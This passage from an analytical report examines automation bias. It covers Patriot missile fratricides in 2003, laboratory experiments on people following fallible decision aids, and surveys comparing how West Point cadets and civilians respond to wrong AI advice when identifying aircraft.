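Central Command's summary differs only in stating that the command post ordered the launch itself. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not check memories against tapes as Fogarty had done for the *Vincennes*. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, lists the shoot-down among its examples of fallible human judgement and argues that leaving the final decision to a person will not prevent such mistakes. The F/A-18 case supports that conclusion, though if Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, because the person who took the last step did not realise it was the last.

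### Why the safeguards failed

The classification rules mattered most in the Tornado's case. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and were broad enough to include a bomber coming in to land. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to fit what Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have increased the chance of missing a weapon that nobody expected. *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre as saying that testers had already seen the system mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in training.

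Mode 4, the system used to identify friendly aircraft, was also a known weakness. The Defense Science Board found that it had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in the region could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Even one misidentification per million observations would produce a few errors in a war of that scale.

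The panel also found that Patriots, radar planes and Aegis ships could not reliably share what they were tracking or establish that two of them were seeing the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion as its closest connection. With a fuller picture, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly. In the F/A-18's case, the batteries and the command post were in contact, but this did not help because they passed the same error between them. A link to a different kind of sensor, or to someone who knew the aircraft's flight plan, would have been more useful than a second Patriot radar.

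Training made it harder for crews to doubt a symbol. The Ministry of Defence summary describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, and had not concentrated on false alarms or on the weapons Iraq possessed. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills". Teaching crews about ghost tracks would also have been difficult. In Kuwait, Riggs saw that the on-site trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, could not get the system to reproduce them.

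Riggs's team also saw that the organisation knew about the problem before the invasion. Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks. Pilots got no warning, and an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

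Riggs puts the number of false tracks in the hundreds. Iraq fired far fewer missiles at areas within Patriot's reach. Patriots engaged nine and left six alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A missile symbol with nothing else to support it was therefore probably false more often than true, and a crew that knew this would have had good reason to check. However, Riggs's sources maintain that the track of White's aircraft looked different from any earlier false track and much more credible.

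### Expert supervisors or better identification

After 1991 the Army reduced both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews. Hawley argues that it should have increased both, because a more automated weapon needs more highly skilled operators. Software handles the routine cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. To recognise these, operators have to know how the software classifies what it detects and where it tends to go wrong. Yet they get less practice than operators who run the engagement themselves, and they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do badly in laboratory experiments too. After the shoot-downs, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

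Hawley therefore wants longer training built around hard cases, and crews who stay long enough to become good at the job. Without that, he argues, a crew supervises in name only and the weapon is in practice fully automatic. But he is no longer sure what training would be adequate, and he thinks reliably supervising a complex automated system may often be too much to expect of anyone. If he is right, extra training can only be part of the remedy.

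*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk by much, because the faulty identification left them too little time and information to overrule the software. The Tornado shoot-down is good evidence for this. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the wrong classification and the launch, whatever the crew's skill. But the inquiry also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. A crew trained on false alarms might have waited, though a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar or killed them in that time.

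Better IFF would have helped White less. A ghost track has no aircraft to send a reply, and a crew would not expect a reply from a ballistic missile. His case also offers some evidence that people could catch the error. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screens showed the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command post. It had authority to shoot but did not, because its officers no longer trusted the system.

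Neither episode shows that years of expertise make the difference. Alpha was further from the apparent threat and had more time, while Echo had just learned what a false track could cause. Echo's distrust was also risky, since a real missile could have been among the fifteen. A launcher control that did not turn "get ready" into "fire", or a display that showed the crew the target's speed without their having to ask, would most directly have saved White.

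Better equipment should still come first, because it removes errors before anyone has to catch them. Some errors will remain, though, and as they become rarer, crews will have fewer chances to learn to recognise them. Hawley does not really dispute the case for better design. *Machine Failing* recounts that his project for the Army began as a study of operators' vigilance and ended with a warning against blaming them for flaws that went back some 20 years in Patriot's development. More recently, *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reported that Navy investigators blamed both rushed training and failed equipment for an American warship's shoot-down of a Navy jet.

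### Changes since 2003

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for approval, and Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more Iraqi missiles came. According to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

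The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was implementing these and the inquiry's other recommendations. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better sharing of tracks. It also asked for new software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

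According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. The same kinds of mistakes recurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

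New equipment has come slowly. Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) describes the operator display's first new look in decades. Judson's *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump* (2023) reports that the Integrated Battle Command System, which links different radars and launchers so that single batteries are less isolated, was approaching full-rate production for the US Army.

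As of 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot. Patriot still has its automatic capability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger each time. Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024.

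## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance

The Patriot crews of 2003 may have believed a false symbol because of their training, or because they lacked time or other information. Investigators could not rerun the night with only one of these factors changed, but psychologists in a laboratory can make an aid fail at chosen moments, keep everything else the same, and count how often people notice.

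### Students with a fallible monitor

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored simulated flight instruments without software with people who had software monitoring the instruments too. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, gives detailed figures.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events occurred 100 times in all, about once every 40 seconds. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers told them that the gauges and the map were always right but that the monitor could be wrong.

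The monitor gave no prompt at six events and a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41 per cent), while students without the monitor missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

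In the experiment reported in the 1999 paper, students with the monitor scored higher over all 100 events, at 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 ordinary events, they gave 83 correct responses and the others about 72. They did worse on the events where the monitor failed, and the claim in the paper's abstract that participants without the monitor outperformed those with it is true only of those events.

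The monitor alone was right on 88 events in 100, and the students using it improved on that by less than one event in 100. The published averages imply that they accepted 94 per cent of its correct prompts and corrected 47 per cent of its errors, so the errors they corrected only just outnumbered the correct prompts they rejected.

The 3 per cent miss rate overstates how well the unaided students did. Skitka counted any button press as noticing a silent event but required the right button for an ordinary event, and the unaided students got only 82 per cent of the ordinary events right. Comparing the two groups on the silent events is still fair, because both were scored the same way.

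The students underestimated the monitor's reliability. On average, they put it at about 82 per cent both for announcing events and for giving instructions, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. Telling them its true error rate would have given them more reason to follow it.

### Pilots, accountability and a second crew member

Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, because students flying for course credit have little to lose. The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

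When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An officer's sincere account of what he or she checked before approving a strike is therefore weak evidence that the check took place. Fogarty had the same difficulty with the accounts of the *Vincennes* crew, and could resolve it only because the ship's Aegis system had recorded data on tape.

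Skitka tested whether a second person would act as a safeguard, using the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The monitor again stayed silent six times and gave six wrong instructions.

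The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 silent events, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time. The second student may have been too busy with arithmetic, or both may have been waiting for the same prompt. Two people who rely on one monitor can make the same error, much as two Patriot radars could produce the same ghost track. Two-person crews of pilots in a parallel NASA study also made these errors, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

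Skitka also varied the instructions given to students. Some were told that they could check the monitor against the gauges, and others that they had to. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the monitor's six wrong instructions. Only the third group did significantly better, and it still followed 43 per cent. Adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference. None of these changes reduced omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirmed when they published the crew study.

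The group ordered to check every instruction followed 55 per cent of the wrong ones. A military rule requiring an officer to review each recommendation is the same kind of order, and it is not evidence that the reviews happen.

### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

The monitor in these experiments both reported events and prescribed a response, so the results cannot show which function caused the harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied the two functions separately in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants worked on a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, deciding which friendly unit should engage which enemy target while also doing a secondary task.

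The experiment compared four kinds of help. An information aid set out relevant data and left the participant to work out the best pairing. Three decision aids narrowed the choice to different degrees, and the most restrictive gave a single recommendation. The aids were right on either 60 or 80 per cent of trials. The researchers measured the speed and accuracy of each decision, performance on the secondary task, and participants' ratings of workload, trust and self-confidence.

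Participants decided faster when the automation was right than when they worked by hand. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong output from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. At 60 per cent, wrong output from either kind of aid reduced accuracy.

The likely reason is that someone with an information aid still has to compare the options, and may notice a figure that does not fit. With a recommendation, the comparison has already been made, so the user has to redo it to find the mistake. But an information aid protects people only if its information is mostly right, because careful reasoning from bad data still leads to bad choices. This is why the advantage disappeared at 60 per cent.

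Rovira and colleagues advised that if designers cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations, they should instead provide information support or tools for inspecting the raw data. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) similarly advises armies to automate information heavily but decisions only moderately unless the automation is fully reliable. One simulation with eighteen people is a narrow basis for such advice, although its task resembled targeting more than gauge monitoring does.

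### Why people stop checking

People over-rely on automation partly because their attention is divided. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated task, occurs when people also have manual tasks that compete for their attention. It occurs in both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

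In Skitka's first experiment, students with the monitor kept the symbol on its target no more accurately than students without it, and found the session just as difficult. If they had merely moved their attention, they should have done better at something else. They may have gained too little spare attention for the experiment to detect, or used it in a way that could not be measured.

Checking also takes effort, and most checks change nothing. If an aid makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and each check takes two minutes, an operator who checks everything will work for about 33 hours to find one error. That is worth the effort if the error would send a bomb to the wrong house, but not if it would send a crate to the wrong depot. Checking less as an aid improves is therefore not automation bias in itself. It becomes bias when the effort saved is too small to justify the risk, as it was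 for students who only had to glance at another part of the screen.

Some people also hand over responsibility to the machine. In Skitka's questionnaire, students who agreed that the monitor had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered after the trials, so some may have been describing behaviour they had just noticed in themselves. Skitka compares this with social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

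These explanations do not show whether people fail to consult readily available contrary evidence, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls weak automation bias, or know of the evidence and still follow the aid, which it calls strong automation bias. Skitka recorded button presses but not eye movements, so either bias could have produced the 65 per cent.

The difference matters for blame and for remedies. The article plausibly links weak automation bias with negligence by the operator, but that judgement depends on whether the operator could have checked the evidence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none to consult. Putting the raw data next to the recommendation could help an operator who has not looked at them, but will do much less for one who has seen and dismissed them.

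### Fewer failures, but a larger share missed

As Hawley noted of Patriot crews, people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. As an aid becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to catch.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy rose and fell. Kahn and colleagues take this to suggest that higher accuracy makes bias more likely. However, automation that varies is less accurate on average and also has periods of low accuracy that may prompt people to start checking again, so steadiness could account for some of the effect.

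An operator who misses a larger share of an aid's errors does not necessarily miss more of them, because a more accurate aid makes fewer errors. If an aid is right in 90 per cent of 1,000 recommendations, it makes 100 errors, and an operator who catches 80 per cent of them misses 20. If an upgrade raises the aid's accuracy to 95 per cent, it makes only 50 errors.

| Share of errors the operator catches after the upgrade | Errors that get through |
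|---|---|
| 80% | 10 |
| 60% | 20 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 20% | 40 |

If an aid makes half as many errors, more will get through only if the operator's miss rate more than doubles, here from 20 per cent to more than 40. An operator who was already missing over half of the errors, as when approval is a formality, cannot double that rate, so the better aid must reduce the total that get through. The risk from a better aid is therefore greatest with crews who were checking well.

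### Gains in routine work, losses at failure

A 2014 meta-analysis tested this trade-off across 18 experiments. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, which the researchers ranked by how late in the work the software took part and how much authority it had. They then ranked the results and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

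| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was generally associated with better routine results and worse results after the automation broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. They found no middle level up to which automation improved routine results without worsening results after a breakdown.

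The breakdown figure is less relevant to military approvals than it looks, because it covers cases where the automation stopped and a person had to do the whole job by hand. When an officer gets a wrong recommendation, the software still seems to be working. The meta-analysis treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness and combined it with other measures, such as questionnaires, so the tau of −0.29 is its nearest result on catching bad advice. Five of those eleven experiments showed a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

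Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a small but consistent loss could produce the same tau as a large one. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked conditions by which differences were statistically significant.

Their most practical finding concerns the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, including the one by Rovira and colleagues, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The −0.90 fits what Rovira and colleagues found about wrong advice, but it does not deserve much confidence because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by researchers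 who also worked on the meta-analysis.

### Students, experts and realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these results come mostly from students doing tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else. One used airline pilots, one used air traffic controllers, and two used military personnel, in one case on work outside their expertise. Of these, only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

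Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found no difference in routine performance or workload across four levels of automation. The operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They developed the argument in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

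Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). They argued that the nuclear experiment's simulation, measures and results were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their view in a reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

There is too little evidence from experts to predict how a trained crew will cope with a breakdown, as the sceptics say. But they have not shown that expertise protects people from wrong advice, since professional pilots made omission and commission errors too. Also, the nuclear experiment automated operating procedures, and carrying out a procedure is a different job from deciding whether a radar contact is hostile.

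The artificial tasks distort the error rates in both directions. In the 1999 experiment, the monitor failed about once every five and a half minutes. A fielded system may go for days or weeks between errors, and if people become less vigilant when errors are rare, operators will miss a larger share than the students did. The students also had instruments they knew were always right. A military operator's second source may be late, ambiguous or missing, so even a vigilant operator can miss an error. On the other hand, nothing bad happened when a student pressed the wrong button, and an experienced operator may notice that a recommendation makes no sense before checking anything. The figures of 41 and 65 per cent come from one task and are not a sound basis for estimating how often officers approve bad targets.

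### Advice from AI

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, as AI advice was spreading through healthcare, law and public administration. They still found over-reliance, which depended on professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard the advice was to verify, as well as on trust and attention.

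In their review, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias, as many designers had hoped they would. An explanation can also increase over-reliance by giving people another reason to agree. Putting more effort into checking did reduce complacency towards wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti favour explanations that prompt users to check for themselves. This is consistent with the failure of Skitka's "Verify" label, which reminded students to check but let them continue without checking. Later design methods try to make checking part of the task.

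The evidence on training is less settled. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Skitka's crew study, however, students told about the typical errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training. Training can evidently reduce one kind of error without eliminating it, at least over a single session. Researchers have only recently begun to test cadets and soldiers to see whether military training does more.

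## Aircraft identification by West Point cadets and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries tried to identify military aircraft with help from an adviser that could be wrong. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become army officers when they graduate.

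### The identification task

Participants had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed how to tell by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone started with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, and most of them had three steps:

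1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
2. A "team member" gave a recommendation. The survey described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still going through it.
3. The participant saw their first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

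The last five rounds were harder than the first five because one of the three features could be completely hidden. In about one round in nine, participants read that the team could not reach them, and the first answer stood.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right. Four of the eight kinds of advice were right, so the adviser was right half the time if each kind came up equally often, as the published totals suggest. The adviser labelled "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the one labelled as still in testing, but participants saw only the labels.

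The test measured commission errors but not omission errors. Measuring omission errors requires an aid that gives no warning when something is wrong and a participant who can still act. In the rounds without advice, participants could not change their answers.

### Experience of AI and willingness to change an answer

The 2022 survey covered about 1,000 people in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn justified testing civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians.

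Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would first rise and then fall as people learned more about it. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They gave each respondent an "AI background" score between 0 and 1, which combined two quiz questions, how the person had come across AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

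Horowitz and Kahn describe the peak as automation bias, but their measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The curve therefore shows who defers to AI more often, but not whether they defer too often. Someone who rarely changes an answer may be judging well when to trust the advice, or may be stubbornly ignoring it.

The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than the rise. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The figure of 16 per cent, calculated from the published coefficients, is for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At the highest scores people had, the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

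Another result comes closer to measuring calibration. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly in practice, and counted only the changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Better judgement could explain the difference, but so could a larger number of wrong first answers, which would give people more chances to improve by changing their minds.

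People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Changes were three to four percentage points more common in the harder rounds. It is hard to say how much of this came from time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

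Respondents were generally more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested. When the adviser was an AI, however, the description made much less difference to people who already distrusted AI. A favourable test report may therefore do little to persuade the operators who are most reluctant to use a system.

### Cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn and colleagues tested the assumption that military personnel would respond like civilians. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

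The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the recommendation against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all selected rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of all selected rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
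| Changed to a wrong answer when AI advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all the selected rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. Even a participant who followed every wrong recommendation could not have had an error rate much above 50 per cent on this measure.

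The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. On this measure, wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve and the public more than one time in six. The cadets' rate is less certain because they made only 20 such errors, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) is still below the public's (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

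Both rates are far below the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's cockpit experiment. The studies differ too much for this to show that people have become more careful. Skitka's students saw the instruction before they answered, and their monitor was usually right. People in the aircraft survey answered before they saw the advice, and some of the wrong advice agreed with a mistake they had already made.

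### When keeping an answer counts as aversion

The share of rounds counted as algorithm aversion was almost identical for cadets and civilians. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer. They acknowledge that this measure does not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

A participant who ignored all advice would score zero for automation bias and about 50 per cent for aversion. Both groups scored close to this, which is mostly a sign that people tend to keep their first answer. This tendency also explains why aversion looks so much more common than bias. Experiments that used a replica of a real targeting aid with Israeli military personnel provide better evidence of aversion. Schneier (2026) summarises them in *AI for Military Support*.

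The aversion figures also appear to include too many rounds. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, this should have happened in only about half the rounds with advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis should include about half of these, but it includes 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 1,592.

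The table therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it was counted as averse to algorithms. The more accurate a group's first answers were, the more often this would happen. Cadets could have been more willing than the public to accept a correction and still have received the same aversion score.

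However, if the cadets did better than the public in the test rounds, as they did in the practice rounds, the real gap in automation bias between the groups is wider than the table shows. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets would have had more right answers to lose.

As the team-accuracy formula implies, the advice helps only if it leads people to correct more answers than they spoil. By a rough estimate from the published counts, which assumes half the advice was right, the public changed about 78 wrong answers to right ones and 143 right answers to wrong ones, so the AI made their results worse. The cadets changed about 29 answers for the better and 20 for the worse. This small gain would vanish if the AI had been right in 249 of the cadets' rounds instead of the assumed 258.

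### Advisers that had passed their tests

Kahn and colleagues give two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and do not explain the difference. The rate is 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in their summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the text comparing types of adviser. The higher figures are probably the better guide to overall behaviour, because they match the 23 per cent for everyone in the 2022 survey. The comparisons here use the lower figures because only those are broken down by adviser.

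| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. Describing the adviser as a human or a machine made no significant difference. Neither description made a significant difference among the young, university-educated civilians.

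Outside a survey, a system that has passed extensive tests usually deserves more reliance, so the cadets were responding to something useful. Their attention to testing also fits the findings of *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), in which American service members' stated trust in AI partners depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

But the label in the survey was no guide to accuracy, and the cadets had no way to discover this. Their response therefore shows that they consider a system's reputation, but does not show whether they can tell when one of its recommendations is wrong. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) blurs this distinction by reporting that cadets looked at the tool's "own confidence indicators", although the adviser never indicated how confident it was about a particular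 aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also had a well-regarded system, and would have needed to know that it was unreliable for that kind of target.

The cadets' opinions of AI were also more mixed than the public's. They were more likely to call it dangerous but less likely to call it sinister. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, but among cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points. People who doubt that AI is more accurate have a reason to keep their own answers.

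### Training as an explanation

Kahn and colleagues think that military education probably helped the cadets. All cadets go through basic training and study warfighting, and West Point teaches them about AI and its responsible use. Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to learn where the systems fail. The researchers say they cannot prove this explanation, but the Defense One headline omits that caution.

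The survey cannot prove that the training had an effect, because nobody assigned it at random or tested the same cadets before and after. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets who volunteered for the survey may have been more interested in the subject than other cadets.

The surveys were also three years apart, which makes the two groups harder to compare. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the public survey and well before the cadets' survey. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the task needs no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they also attribute the cadets' higher scores for AI background partly to the spread of AI tools since 2022. If those tools changed the cadets, they may have changed other young people too. The comparison group also came from nine countries, and the adjusted rates do not account for nationality.

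Effort may explain more of the gap than either training or timing. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, even though the pictures were clear and they had as much time as they wanted. Many of them probably misunderstood the task or did not try hard. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias often came from paid online participants with no stake in the task, and was weaker or absent when experts did familiar work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

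The gap remained in the rates adjusted for practice scores, which counts against the idea that the cadets were simply better at recognising aircraft. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and an even cruder measure of how hard someone tried later.

The same analysis also poses a problem for the training explanation. If learning about AI protects people from following bad advice, those with more AI background should have made fewer errors, but background made no detectable difference once the analysis separated cadets from civilians. The analysis may have missed an effect because it looked for a steady rise or fall, not a curve like the one in the 2022 survey. Another possible reason is that the index of AI background measures general exposure to AI rather than practice in checking its output.

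Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' higher scores place them further along that curve, towards better calibration. The cadets averaged 0.41. In the 2022 model, willingness to change an answer peaks at a calculated score of about 0.42, so an average cadet would be close to the peak. The two studies weighted the index differently, so the comparison is inexact, but the curve gives little reason to expect cadets to be more resistant to changing an answer than the public.

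Experiments with doctors suggest that AI education has limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given advice with serious errors scored significantly lower than those given sound advice. The programme did not prevent this harm, though it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

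On-screen information can help people who already have AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which half the cases contained wrong advice. Some physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other AI models. They scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendation. The general accuracy figure resembles the testing label that influenced the cadets, but the cadets had no equivalent of the traffic-light rating to warn them about a particular case.

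Expertise can also make people reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors failed to benefit from correct AI suggestions more often than laypeople did in three of the four presentation formats. The two groups did not differ significantly in the fourth, where the AI explained its reasoning in text. An army that trains its officers to doubt recommendations would also need to check whether they reject correct ones, and the aircraft survey's measure of aversion is too crude for that.

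A stronger test would give AI training to a random half of a group of cadets, then compare how the two halves respond to right advice, wrong advice and an aid that gives no advice. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-authors want similar experiments with sergeants, older officers and other military branches, whose experience could make them more or less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice.

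## Shooting decisions by Australian cadets and Israeli soldiers

Studies in Australia and Israel involved graver decisions than the West Point study, where cadets only had to say whose aircraft they were looking at. Australian cadets decided whether to shoot a person on a screen, and the machine's labels had no measurable effect on their decisions. Israeli soldiers decided whether to approve a strike, and they were less willing to do so when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from people.

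### The Australian experiment

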